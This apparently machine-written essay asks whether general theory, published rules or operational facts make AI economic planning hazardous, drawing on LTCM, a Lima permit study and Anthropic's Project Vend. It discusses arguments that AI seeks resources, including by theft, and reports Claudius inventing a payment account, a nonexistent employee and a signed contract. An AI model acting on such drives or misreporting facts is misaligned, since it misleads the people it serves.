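# General Economic and Legal Theory versus Specific Operational Facts as Levels of Hazard in AI Systems

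## General theory, published rules and operational facts

Some proposals for safer artificial intelligence would limit what a system knows about human economies and institutions, so that it cannot make plans in those areas. The limit could apply to general theory, such as how markets set prices, why banks ask for security on loans, and what courts do about a broken contract. It could also apply to particulars, such as an account number, the name of the official who approves payments, or a flaw in one firm's software. A plan to gain money or influence usually draws on both. Withholding theory is very different from withholding particulars, because theory is in every library and applies to thousands of cases, while a particular may be known to only two people and be useless within a week.

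### A loan against an overvalued asset

A lender advances cash against collateral, an asset it may keep if the borrower fails to repay. Suppose it lends 70 per cent of an asset's quoted price, and a block of rarely traded shares is quoted at $2 million but would sell for at most $1 million. If the owner pledges the shares, borrows $1.4 million and never repays, the lender is left with shares worth $1 million, and the owner is $400,000 better off than after an honest sale. With a quoted price p, a resale value v and a lending ratio λ, the owner gains by defaulting whenever λp is greater than v. At a lending ratio of 70 per cent, the quoted price has to exceed the resale value by about 43 per cent.

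So far the plan uses only general theory, so nobody can act on it yet. General theory is knowledge of how markets, courts or bureaucracies work in principle, and it applies to many cases without naming any. The piece used here, which finance students learn early, is that the right to surrender collateral instead of repaying a loan works like an option to sell the asset at a fixed price.

The borrower next has to read a lender's terms. They state which assets the lender accepts and whether it values them at the last trade, at a monthly average or by appraisal. They also state whether the lender can pursue a defaulting borrower's other property. If it can, the $400,000 disappears. The borrower also has to consider the law on false statements to lenders, which may determine whether the deal is a hard bargain or a fraud. All of these are published rules, the public text that governs an actual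 institution. Published rules include statutes, an airline's contract of carriage and the source code of a smart contract (a program on a blockchain that holds and moves assets automatically).

The remaining information consists of operational facts, which are particulars about a single target or transaction. Examples are how much cash a particular lender has available this week, the login for the account that holds the shares, and whether the loan officer who approves valuations looks at trading volume or just copies down the quote.

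Legal plans can be divided into the same three levels. A company that wants to wear down a creditor can start from the general point that legal claims expire, so delay benefits whoever owes money. The published rule is England's Limitation Act 1980, which sets a six-year limit for most contract claims. The operational facts are the date this company broke this contract and whether the creditor's lawyers have noted the deadline.

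*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) draws a similar distinction for dangerous knowledge in general. A "data hazard" comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An "idea hazard" comes from a general idea without the detail, such as using a fission reaction to make a bomb. The distinction has no middle level for published rules, such as terms of service. A bomb doesn't depend on such rules, but markets and courts do, so it matters a good deal whether the rules are treated as general ideas or specific data.

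### Derivable, findable and arbitrary facts

Operational facts differ in how an outsider could come by them, and the difference decides whether withholding them achieves anything.

Some operational facts are derivable, meaning that theory and context are enough to work them out. If a borrower owes $700,000 against 10,000 shares, and the terms force a sale once the debt passes 80 per cent of the shares' value, nobody needs to disclose the price that triggers the sale. It is $700,000 ÷ (0.8 × 10,000), or $87.50 a share. Similarly, if a contract was breached on 3 March 2021 and the time limit is six years, the creditor's deadline falls in March 2027.

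Anyone can find some operational facts in public records. Britain's companies register lists mortgages and other charges over companies' property, so a stranger can see which assets a company has already pledged. A court's docket shows which judge is assigned to a pending case.

Arbitrary facts are neither derivable nor findable. The standard economic example is a randomly generated password. A legal example is a court that assigns cases by lot among twelve judges. Before the draw, nobody can work out from the law which judge will get a case. Once the clerk enters the result, that fact becomes findable, so these labels describe a fact at a given moment. The loan officer's habits are harder to classify because no register lists them, yet they are hardly random. People tend to gain this kind of knowledge by being there. The economist Friedrich Hayek tied it to particular times and places, and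 the philosopher Michael Polanyi to skills that nobody can fully write down.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) deals with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptably low. It describes a type of claim called "knowledge-limited", such as the claim that a system "cannot retrieve or deduce information outside the approved knowledge base". Retrieval corresponds to findable facts and deduction to derivable ones. Preventing deduction looks much harder than preventing retrieval, because a developer can cut a network connection, but a system needs only division to work out the $87.50.

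Arbitrary facts, such as passwords, need a different kind of protection. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) defines an agent's accessible knowledge as whatever it can read under its initial permissions. If the agent obtains more by hacking or coercion, Luuk treats that as a gain in control, meaning the set of actions open to it, which then increases its knowledge. On this view, protecting a password depends on access security and has little to do with what the system learned in training.

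### Domain-restricted AI and resource acquisition

A domain-restricted AI is a system that its developers deliberately keep ignorant of some subjects so that it cannot plan in them. *Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 post by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, presented an early version of the idea, calling for more work on advanced systems that contain no model of human psychology or preferences. For example, if a system that designs a city's transit network knows nothing about what people approve of, human reviewers' approval is decent evidence that its design is good. If the system has that knowledge, it may have merely produced a design that suits the reviewers. Kumar and Garrabrant also argued that a good psychological model would help a system infer which loopholes its overseers might overlook. They conceded that it is unclear how to get useful work from a system without such a model,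 and that even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever wrote them.

Developers can create this ignorance in two main ways: by filtering the training data, or by "machine unlearning", which suppresses a capability after training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists both as current research priorities and classes unlearning under "limited generality". Its examples of what to remove are knowledge of biological hazards and the ability to make fake nude images. It reports that making unlearning robust is a persistent challenge, and that nobody yet understands for which types of capability data curation works. Economics and law seem hard to remove, because prices, debts, contracts and officials appear in novels and newspapers as well as in textbooks, so there is no distinct set of documents to filter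 out.

The reason to single out this subject is resource acquisition, which means gaining money, assets, computing power or institutional leverage as a step towards some further goal. The computer scientist Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to acquire resources. He called such tendencies "drives" because they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, explained that more space, time, energy and matter make almost all goals easier to achieve. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the example of a robot built only to win chess games. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it will develop subgoals of getting both. A goal about chess does not exclude breaking into computers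 or robbing banks to get them. Omohundro also lists trade as a method of acquiring resources, along with manipulation and theft.

The argument has had critics, some of them sympathetic. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares found it intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical, and tried to formalize it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to test it, asking what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were picked at random. Gallow found some biases, including one towards choices that leave less to chance and one towards keeping its present desires, but the models gave no general reason to expect the agent to gather resources. A fair reply is that these models contain little resembling the case at issue, where an agent gathers resources now to use later.

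Restriction proposals can be justified whether or not an AI system has a drive of its own. A user may still ask a system without one to make money, and a mistaken instruction to cut costs or raise revenue would lead it to use the same knowledge.

### What to ask of a plan

Three questions help in judging which level of knowledge makes a plan hazardous. At which level was knowledge still missing when everything else was available? Could theory have supplied the missing knowledge? Would the plan have failed without the theory, or without the operational facts?

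The scarce ingredient in a hazard may not be the only one whose removal would prevent it. Every fire needs oxygen, but investigators name the match as the cause because the oxygen was there anyway. Firefighters can still put out the fire by cutting off the oxygen. In the loan plan, the bottleneck is finding a badly overpriced asset that some lender will accept. Theory narrows the search to rarely traded assets with stale quotes but doesn't identify a specific one. The plan fails without those specifics, and it probably fails without the theory too, unless somebody has given the borrower a recipe. Luuk allows for that exception, since an agent with good enough written procedures and the access to carry them out can get results without much intelligence. Presumably it could also do so without knowing much economics.

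### Whether theory is harmless

One position holds that theory is harmless because everyone has it. Millions of people understand collateral and very few of them have cheated a lender, so understanding collateral cannot explain who cheats. Bostrom's example of a burglar supports the same point, since knowing where the money is and when the family will be home helps a burglar more than a course in criminology would. Luuk gives the position its most developed support, though Luuk's argument concerns knowledge and access in general. Luuk ranks control first, then knowledge, then intelligence. Rulers of ordinary ability have done enormous damage with little grasp of economics, because they controlled budgets and armies. In Luuk's simulations of a digital setting, a superintelligent searcher finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When Luuk added checkpoints that required authorization,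 the advantage fell to 2.8 times. The simulations illustrate Luuk's assumptions and do not measure any deployed system, but the mechanism is plausible because a fast planner waits as long for authorization as a slow one does.

Removing theory would also be expensive. A system that has never heard of interest cannot help anybody choose a mortgage.

Everyone has the theory, so it does not separate thieves from other people, but a system without the theory might still be unable to manage the theft. Luuk's own best illustration of a knowledge limit is a limit of theory rather than of secret facts such as an account number. Archimedes, however brilliant, could not have discovered relativity because he lacked algebraic notation, calculus and centuries of observations.

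The opposing position is that particulars are easy to find and that a system can use theory to work out which ones to look for. Bostrom says of idea hazards that for a suitably prepared developer "the details can be figured out". He also points out that an adversary must search a vast number of possible ways of doing harm, so anything that narrows the search raises the risk, even if every item was already public. Particulars are also replaceable. If the name of one careless loan officer is hidden, the plan can use another, but without the idea of collateral no plan of that kind is possible.

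Arbitrary facts are a problem for this position, because a password can't be derived from any theory of banking. Its defenders can answer that theory may suggest a plan that needs no password, or a person who could be talked into revealing one. Luuk replies to the second suggestion that deceiving one employee is not enough where an institution requires several people and a separate channel of approval for a transfer.

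The theory itself may also be hard to withhold. Luuk discusses Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence could infer a great deal from little evidence, which would make withholding information an unreliable safeguard. Luuk replies that reasoning has to wait for confirmation, as physicists waited from 1964 to 2012 for the Higgs boson. This reply is good for physics but weaker for finance, where checking today's price can confirm a guess. Luuk accepts that purely digital settings are the exception, including machine-speed financial transfers.

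Theory helps the search more when useful particulars are rare, and a formula of Luuk's gives a rough estimate of how much. An agent chooses among leads, of which a fraction r are good. With probability β it goes straight to a good lead, and otherwise it picks at random, so its chance of picking a good one is β + (1 − β)r. Luuk uses β for intelligence, but a sound theory steers a search in the same way. If one lead in a hundred is good, an agent with no guidance (β = 0) needs 100 tries on average, and an agent with β = 0.9 needs about 1.1. If half the leads are good, the averages are 2 and 1.05.

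Each try takes the same effort for both agents, and the easier it is to find particulars by trying, the weaker the claim that theory is needed to find them. A hundred database queries take a minute or so, so an agent could almost do without the theory. But a hundred loan applications that a person has to read take months, and by then somebody at the lender has probably noticed.

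## Long-Term Capital Management: what financial theory left out

The collapse of Long-Term Capital Management is a good test of how much general theory helps a plan to make money, because few groups have known more theory than the fund's partners. It was a hedge fund, a private investment fund for institutions and the rich, and began trading in February 1994. Many regarded its founder, John Meriwether, as the most talented bond trader of his generation, and he brought colleagues from the investment bank Salomon Brothers. Two of the partners, Robert C. Merton and Myron Scholes, won the 1997 Nobel prize in economics for their work on pricing options. Another, David Mullins, had been vice chairman of the Federal Reserve. Sungard's *Case Study* (2006) puts the starting capital at $1.3 billion and describes the plan as combining academics' models with traders' judgement.

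The plan worked for four years. Investors earned 19.9 per cent after fees from February to December 1994, according to the sociologist MacKenzie's *Arbitrage*, a 2006 study that draws on interviews with the partners and their rivals. Returns were about 40 per cent in both 1995 and 1996 and slightly under 20 per cent in 1997, according to the official inquiry, the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999). A dollar invested at the start had grown to roughly $2.80 by the end of 1997, when the fund returned $2.7 billion to its investors. This cut its capital to $4.8 billion, but the fund apparently kept its positions as large as before.

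On 17 August 1998 Russia devalued the rouble and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors around the world sold whatever seemed risky or hard to sell and bought the safest government bonds. The fund held little Russian debt, but it lost $1.8 billion that month, or 44 per cent of its capital. At the end of August it had $2.3 billion of capital and more than $125 billion of assets, and it kept losing money in September. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought the main creditors together, and on 23 September fourteen banks and securities firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90 per cent of the fund. The Reserve Bank hosted and encouraged the talks but provided no money. The partners' own stake, worth $1.6 billion at the start of the year, had fallen to $30 million by November, according to GAO's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors.

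### How a convergence trade makes and loses money

Most of the fund's trades were bets that the prices of two similar assets would converge. In a convergence trade, the assets are nearly perfect substitutes, and the trader expects the gap to close by a known date. GAO gives the example of two US Treasuries, one newly issued and one slightly older. Both are debts of the same government, but the new one is easier to sell, so some investors pay more for it. Its higher price means a lower yield, so the older bond yields slightly more. For 30-year bonds in the 1990s, the difference was rarely much more than a tenth of a percentage point.

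Suppose the gap is 10 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). The trader buys $1 billion of the old bond and borrows most of the price against the bond, in a deal known as a repo. The lender holds back about 2 per cent as protection, so the trader pays in $20 million, and keeps another $20 million in reserve against losses. The trader therefore has $40 million of equity, or their own money, behind $1 billion of bonds, which is leverage of 25-to-1. The trader also borrows $1 billion of the new bond from an owner, sells it, and plans to buy it back later. If interest rates in general rise, the old bond loses value, but the new one becomes cheaper to buy back by nearly the same amount, so the trader's profit or loss depends only on the gap between the two yields.

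A change of one basis point in the yield of a bond this long moves its price by about 0.125 per cent, or $1.25 million on a $1 billion position. Once the Treasury issues a newer bond, the reason for the gap should disappear. If the whole 10-basis-point gap closes, the trader makes $12.5 million before financing costs. That is 1.25 per cent of the bonds' value but 31 per cent of the equity. If the gap first widens by 15 basis points, the trader is down $18.75 million, or 47 per cent of the equity. If it widens by 32, the equity is gone, and the trader will no longer hold the position if the gap later closes.

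The fund often did this with interest-rate swaps, contracts in which one party pays a fixed interest rate and the other a floating rate. MacKenzie describes a $5 billion position that needed only $100 million to $125 million of capital and earned $35 million within eight months. The gap in such trades is the swap spread, the difference between the fixed rate on a swap and the yield on a government bond. In past data the US spread had a standard deviation of about 12 basis points a year, and the partners assumed 15 to be safe. From June–July to September 1998, the average US spread widened by 23 basis points and the British one by 40. A position as sensitive as the one MacKenzie describes would lose 72 per cent of its equity if the spread widened by 23 basis points, and more than all of it at 40.

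### What happened on the way

The theory behind these trades has a good record of predicting where prices end up. Royal Dutch and Shell Transport, for example, split the income of a single oil group 60 to 40, so their shares should have traded in a fixed ratio. In 1997 Royal Dutch was about 8 per cent too expensive by that ratio, and the fund bet that the premium would shrink. During the crisis the premium at times rose above 17 per cent. It vanished in the spring of 2001, more than a year after the fund's new owners had finished selling the portfolio.

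How far a gap widens before it closes depends on who else holds the trade, when they will have to sell, and how lenders behave in the meantime. These are operational facts that no formula for pricing bonds contains.

Many traders held the same positions as the fund in 1998, largely because it had done so well. Bosses at other firms asked their traders why they couldn't make $2 billion a year too. The partners tried to hide their trades, partly by using different counterparties for the two halves of a trade, but a bank that saw one half could narrow down the other. Richard Roll, who ran mortgage research at Goldman Sachs in the 1980s, told MacKenzie that less expert traders watched what Meriwether's group at Salomon bought and then adjusted their own models until the models agreed with those purchases. *Deliberate Limits to Arbitrage* (Makarov 2018) models the same difficulty. An arbitrageur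 who reveals a position also reveals the idea behind it, and has no property right in the idea. The fund's rivals were therefore using general theory and a single observed transaction to work out its operational facts.

By the summer of 1998, MacKenzie argues, the copies added up to a "superportfolio" of overlapping positions. Salomon was an early seller. The chairman of Travelers, the conglomerate that had taken over the bank in 1997, closed its US arbitrage desk in July 1998 after the desk had lost about $200 million. Another desk, which was not accountable for the losses, sold the positions quickly, and everybody with similar trades lost money as prices moved. More firms sold after the Russian default, because some managers disliked the daily swings, some hedge funds feared that clients would leave, and some trading desks had reached their risk limits.

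Lenders made matters worse. As prices moved against the fund, it had to hand collateral to the banks on the other side of its contracts. In September so few people were trading that many contracts had no clear market price. A bank that feared the fund would fail had a strong incentive to choose a valuation that entitled it to more collateral. Eric Rosenfeld, one of the partners, estimated that this cost the fund about $1 billion on stock-index options alone, nearly half of its September losses.

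The partners knew that imitation would make unrelated trades move together, so they ran their risk calculations with correlations of about 0.3, although the data showed 0.1 or less. In the crisis, correlations were around 0.7. The partners also assumed that if a gap grew unusually wide, other arbitrageurs would buy and stop it growing. This inference is sound if the other arbitrageurs have spare money, but in August 1998 almost all of them were selling.

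Nobody could have predicted the closing of Salomon's desk from financial theory, because it followed from a takeover and one chairman's decision. The bank made the closure public on 7 July, almost six weeks before the Russian default, but the announcement did not show how many other firms would have to sell.

### The evidence for imitation

A simpler explanation is that investors everywhere wanted safety, and the fund happened to own the less safe half of each pair. To distinguish this from forced selling by imitators, MacKenzie looked for trades where the two explanations predict different outcomes. A general rush to safety should widen swap spreads in every country. Forced selling should widen them most where the fund and its imitators had bet that they would narrow, and should narrow them where the fund had bet that they would widen.

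| Country | The fund's bet on the swap spread | Average, June–July 1998 (basis points) | Average, September 1998 (basis points) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Narrowing | 41 | 64 | +23 |
| United Kingdom | Narrowing | 52 | 92 | +40 |
| France | Widening | 17 | 23 | +6 |
| Japan | Neutral overall | 34 | 41 | +7 |

Stock-index options show a similar pattern. The fund had sold long-dated options on five major indices, and the volatility implied by their prices rose by 7 to 9.5 percentage points. On Japan's Nikkei index, where the fund had sold no such options, implied volatility rose by 4.7 points. Price data exist for nine of the fund's thirteen largest positions. MacKenzie finds that the price movements in all nine fit the forced-selling account, while five of them do not fit a rush to safety.

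This is decent evidence, though the prices come from JWM Partners, the fund's successor, and nobody knows exactly what the imitators held. The people interviewed also had some reason to prefer an explanation other than their own recklessness. A comparison with September 2001 provides weaker evidence. Investors again rushed to safety after the attacks, but JWM Partners came through unharmed, at a time when perhaps a tenth as much money was in such trades. JWM was also using less leverage than the old fund had, so it is unclear whether less imitation or less borrowing protected it.

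### A theory of the danger

Economists had described this kind of failure a year before it happened. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) starts with two contracts for the same German government bonds, priced at DM240,000 in London and DM245,000 in Frankfurt. An arbitrageur buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and deposits DM6,500 as security. If the Frankfurt price then rises to DM250,000, the exchange demands another DM5,000, even though anyone entering the trade now could make twice the profit. An arbitrageur who cannot raise the money has to close the position at a loss.

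Their model adds clients who cannot judge a strategy and so go by its results. An asset will certainly be worth 1 at the end, but pessimistic traders have depressed its price. Arbitrageurs invest the 0.2 they manage, and the price settles at 0.9. For every 10 per cent they lose, their funds shrink by 12 per cent, because clients withdraw money on top of the loss. If the pessimists then reduce their demand by another 0.1, the arbitrageurs' funds drop from 0.2 to 0.164 and the price falls by 0.136 to 0.764, so the price falls by more than demand did. The asset now offers a 31 per cent return, up from 11 per cent, but the arbitrageurs have had to sell a little of it when they would most like to buy.

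Theory in the broad sense therefore did cover the danger, and anyone at the fund could have read about it in the *Journal of Finance*. But the model does not supply its own inputs. With the numbers above, arbitrageurs should invest everything if the chance of deeper pessimism is below 35 per cent, and hold some cash back if it is higher. To estimate that chance in early 1998, the fund would have needed to know roughly how much money was in the same trades and how easily its owners would be scared off.

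The partners had guarded against the client withdrawals in this model by requiring investors to leave their money in the fund for at least three years. The trouble came instead from creditors, whose withdrawals Shleifer and Vishny had thought might matter at least as much as those of clients. A published warning like this was useful for identifying what to find out.

### Access, credentials and borrowed money

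The profits of the good years depended on more than theory. At Salomon, Rosenfeld had priced bond options with much simpler models than those in his academic work, and he thought the difference did not matter. The Royal Dutch trade was already so well known that it needed no secret mathematics. Meriwether told MacKenzie that mathematics helped, but that experience of how the bond market was organized was "more important". He would not trade on a price gap until he thought he knew why it existed.

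Differences in bond prices often came from a published rule. Until 1995, for example, Italy withheld a 12.5 per cent tax on bond interest. Foreign investors could claim it back, but this took time and a capable back office, so Italian bonds were cheap for anyone who had both. Sometimes the differences came from an operational fact about who held which bonds. Meriwether's group at Salomon also spent a lot of time with the staff who arranged repo loans. Rosenfeld compared this work to a clerk's job, but the group did it because the staff knew what the traders could borrow and on what terms.

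The fund needed good borrowing terms, because the trade in the worked example returns 1.25 per cent without borrowing, and few investors would bother with that. It dealt with over 75 counterparties, some of which asked for no security at the start of a contract. According to GAO, many lenders relied on a "halo" effect, in which the partners' credentials took the place of ordinary credit checks. Theory therefore helped the fund apart from any use in finding good trades, because having two famous economists as partners made it easier to borrow. An unknown trader with identical models would have had much worse terms. Some firms, however, refused to deal with the fund because they expected to learn too little about its strategies.

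The returns may not measure skill well. Edwards (1999), in *Hedge Funds and the Collapse of Long-Term Capital Management*, offers three possible explanations for high hedge-fund returns: inefficient prices, talented managers, and payment for taking large risks. If the last explains much of the fund's record, its profits in 1995 and 1996 were partly payment for risking losses like those of 1998.

Leverage is a rival explanation for the collapse, and the President's Working Group on Financial Markets made it the main policy issue. Arithmetic supports this explanation. If the fund had kept the $2.7 billion it returned to investors and made the same trades with the same losses, it would have ended August with about $5 billion. In the bond example, leverage of 10-to-1 would reduce the loss from a 15-basis-point move to 19 per cent of the equity and the profit from a successful trade to 12.5 per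 cent. The lower profit helps explain why the fund did not choose that level of leverage.

Other firms borrowed as heavily. GAO compares the fund's leverage ratio of 28-to-1 at the end of 1997 with 34-to-1 at Goldman Sachs and 30-to-1 at Merrill Lynch. The comparison makes the fund look somewhat safer than it was, because big securities firms had other income and, according to their regulator, less volatile assets.

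The fund's leverage is hard to separate from its partners' ignorance. Whether leverage of 25-to-1 is reckless depends on how far a price gap can widen before it closes, and in 1998 that depended on other investors' positions. The partners would presumably have borrowed less if they had known the size of the superportfolio. They could also have borrowed less if they had only suspected how little they knew, and the fund might have survived without their learning anything more. Spare capital can make up for missing operational facts, though it lowers returns.

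### A more capable reasoner

We cannot conclude from one fund's failure that a more capable reasoner would have failed too. The partners could have inferred some of what they missed. Their rivals reconstructed trades from fragments of information, and market makers in Chicago seem to have bought Treasury futures a minute or two before the fund's broker did, perhaps because they noticed the broker's staff arriving on the trading floor. A better reasoner with the same data might have noticed how crowded the trades had become, but it would still have had to guess at decisions that other people had not yet made. If several such reasoners were trading at once, they would probably find the same opportunities and build a superportfolio of their own.

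The fund failed because its partners lacked certain facts, but it could still do harm without them. The fund estimated that a default would cost its 17 largest counterparties $3 billion to $5 billion in total, and Federal Reserve officials feared that some credit and interest-rate markets might stop working for a day or longer. The partners had built up more than $125 billion of assets without knowing who else held the same trades.

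## Tacit and local knowledge: a workshop permit in Lima and a shop run by an AI

The partners of Long-Term Capital Management knew how bonds should be priced but not who else would have to sell them. Two older arguments, one from economics and one from philosophy, suggest that this kind of ignorance is normal, because much useful knowledge never reaches the people who have the theory. Writers often cite the two together, but the economic argument is about facts scattered among many people, while the philosophical one is about skills that nobody can put fully into words.

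### Hayek and Polanyi

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues against central economic planning on the grounds that no planning board ever has the data it needs. If a board knew everybody's preferences, every stock of materials and every method of production, finding the best use for it all would be a mathematical problem, and economists had already worked out the conditions for a solution. But this knowledge is scattered among millions of people, each of whom knows something about "the particular circumstances of time and place". Hayek's examples include a shipper who fills half-empty cargo ships and an estate agent who hears of temporary openings. Both need to know about particular ships or properties, but neither needs to know more economics than their rivals.

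The board could ask for reports, but a national report consists of statistics, and a clerk compiling them has to lump together items that differ in location or quality. A decision may depend on those differences, so Hayek wanted decisions left to people who know the circumstances. They still need to know something about the rest of the economy, and they can learn most of it from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less tin without finding out whether a mine has closed.

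In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Polanyi (1962) starts from the observation that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". People who can ride a bicycle usually can't explain how they stay upright. According to physics, a rider who leans at an angle θ while travelling at speed v keeps balance by steering along a curve of radius v²/(g tan θ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres. Hardly any cyclist knows this formula, and learning it would not stop a beginner from falling off.

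Polanyi explains the gap by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. Cyclists attend to the road while relying on many small sensations of tilt and pressure that they don't attend to. If they concentrate on one of those sensations, it loses its meaning as part of the ride, so they can't use the sensations and examine them in order to describe them at the same time.

Local knowledge, by contrast, usually fits in a message. The shipper could tell a competitor about the half-empty ship in one sentence, and the competitor could act on it the same afternoon. That makes it easy to steal, though it goes out of date quickly. A skill lasts for years, but a learner gets it mostly through practice.

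Hayek argued against a board running a whole economy, though his argument is sometimes taken to mean that no machine could ever manage economic affairs well. An agent that runs one shop needs to know the circumstances of that shop, but it can rely on prices instead of learning much about anywhere else.

### Registering a workshop in Lima

In the 1980s the Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto wanted to know why so many Peruvians worked illegally. They spent almost two-thirds of their working hours outside the law, according to Reason's *What's Wrong with Latin American Economies?*, a first-hand account from de Soto's institute. The institute tested how much of a burden the law was by trying to comply with it, rather than by asking lawyers. It set up a garment workshop with two sewing machines on the outskirts of Lima and sent four students, one of them a lawyer, from one office window to the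 next to make it legal. De Soto published the results in the book *The Other Path*.

The students worked six hours a day and finished after 289 days, or 1,734 hours. But de Soto told NPR (2015) that it took at least 278 eight-hour days, or 2,224 hours. The workshop needed 11 permits from seven ministries. In a passage that Patheos reprints, de Soto puts the cost at $1,231, or 31 times the monthly minimum wage, for a business designed to run with one worker.

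Officials asked the team for bribes ten times. According to Crisis Magazine's *Peru's Silent Revolution*, the team had decided to pay only when it could not get approval any other way, and it paid twice.

The permits and ministries were in the published rules, so a patient reader could have found them in a library. General theory also predicts that an official who can block an application may charge for letting it through. But the students had to apply to learn the operational facts: which officials would ask for money, and which two of the ten they would have to pay.

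Once the students knew about the bribes, they could have written them down for the next applicant, so this knowledge was local but not tacit. There may also have been a tacit skill, such as judging from an official's manner whether refusing to pay would end the application. The students could do without it because they tried to avoid paying each time, though this probably accounted for some of the 289 days.

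That policy makes the result harder to interpret, because it shows how long registration took for people who were determined to be honest and had no connections. An applicant who knew whom to pay might have finished much sooner. The test also covered only one workshop, and the institute that registered it was campaigning against the system it was measuring.

The institute repeated the experiment in New York, where registration took four hours. Registration in Lima had taken about 433 times as long, although the two procedures may not have covered quite the same permissions. Even if the true ratio is much smaller, the contrast suggests that local knowledge matters more the further officials depart from the published rules. Somebody who knew only the rules could probably have registered the New York firm, but in Lima they would have been stuck at the first official who insisted on a bribe.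 Most Peruvians avoided the problem by not registering.

### An office shop run by a language model

A language model has been trained on far more economics and law than the students had read, but it can't take a bus to a ministry and stand at the counter, as they could. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems for safety, put one in charge of a small shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment.

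The model, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on the office's messaging system. It could search the web, keep notes and email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and answered questions for free. They also acted as the wholesaler, but Claudius was not told this.

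Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When a customer wanted a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. It still lost money, and the table sorts its main errors by whether it could have obtained the fact it needed.

| What Claudius did | Could it have had the relevant fact? |
|---|---|
| Passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online | Yes, from a web search |
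| Quoted prices for metal cubes that were below cost | Yes, but it quoted without doing any research |
| Charged $3.00 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where it was free | Yes, a customer pointed it out |
| Gave staff 25 per cent off when nearly all the customers were staff | Yes, an employee pointed it out |
| Told customers to pay into an account that did not exist | Probably, by asking Andon Labs |

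The free Coke Zero in the fridge is an example of local knowledge, which no book on retailing would contain. Claudius received this fact in writing but did not change its own price for the drink. Customers also talked it into handing out numerous discount codes, and it gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. After the employee objected, it announced that it would abolish the codes, but within days it was offering them again. These were errors of judgement. Anthropic guesses that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests.

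The Irn-Bru offer required even less local knowledge. Claudius needed only two prices to work out that the sale could earn up to $85 before delivery costs, and didn't need to know why anyone in San Francisco wanted the drink so badly. Hayek argued that people can rely on prices without having such knowledge, and a seller who knew very little about the customers could have used them here.

The invented payment account is different, because an account name is arbitrary and can't be worked out from theory. When Claudius lacked the name, it made up a plausible one. It did something similar at the end of March, when it reported a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. People usually realize when they don't know an account number. A missing operational fact is less likely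 to stop a system that lacks this awareness, though its action will usually fail.

### What improved in the second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* follow-up, published in December 2025, reports much better results. Claudius ran first on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later on 4.5, and the business had expanded to New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared.

Some of the changes supplied local facts. The inventory system now always showed what Claudius had paid for each item, and a customer database tracked orders and deliveries. Others made up for poor judgement. Anthropic told Claudius to check prices and delivery times before answering a request, which led to higher prices and longer but more realistic waiting times. Anthropic counts this among the most effective changes and compares it to the way procedures and checklists preserve an organisation's memory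 of past mistakes.

A second agent, given the role of chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after it was introduced, but it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it, and refunds tripled. It used the same underlying model as the first agent, so it had many of the same blind spots.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from better models, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same period, and the employees were growing tired of haggling. When Anthropic gave the system to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who had not grown tired of haggling, they talked it into giving away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

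Some of the remaining mistakes were about published rules. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. Claudius also offered somebody $10 an hour to guard the fridge, well below California's minimum wage. Both rules are easy to look up and were very probably in the models' training data, but the models failed to recall them when they were needed.

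### The shops and tests of 2026

Andon Labs then gave its agents larger businesses to run. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card, internet access and instructions to open a store and make a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna chose the stock, set the opening hours and commissioned a muralist. Luna also hired two full-time workers, though Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026). The store opened in April 2026. By mid-September, $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left, and sales were far below the cost of running the model.

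The store's workers hold much of the local knowledge. One clerk told a reporter that it was "almost like I'm running the store". He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions to check something in the back room because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover built into the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. He still considers Luna a decent manager and praises its flexibility when staff need time off.

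Luna was slow to dismiss another worker for a different reason. It had lost track of an attendance policy it had written months earlier. The worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its own records. The policy was specific to this shop and already written down, so the failure was one of memory.

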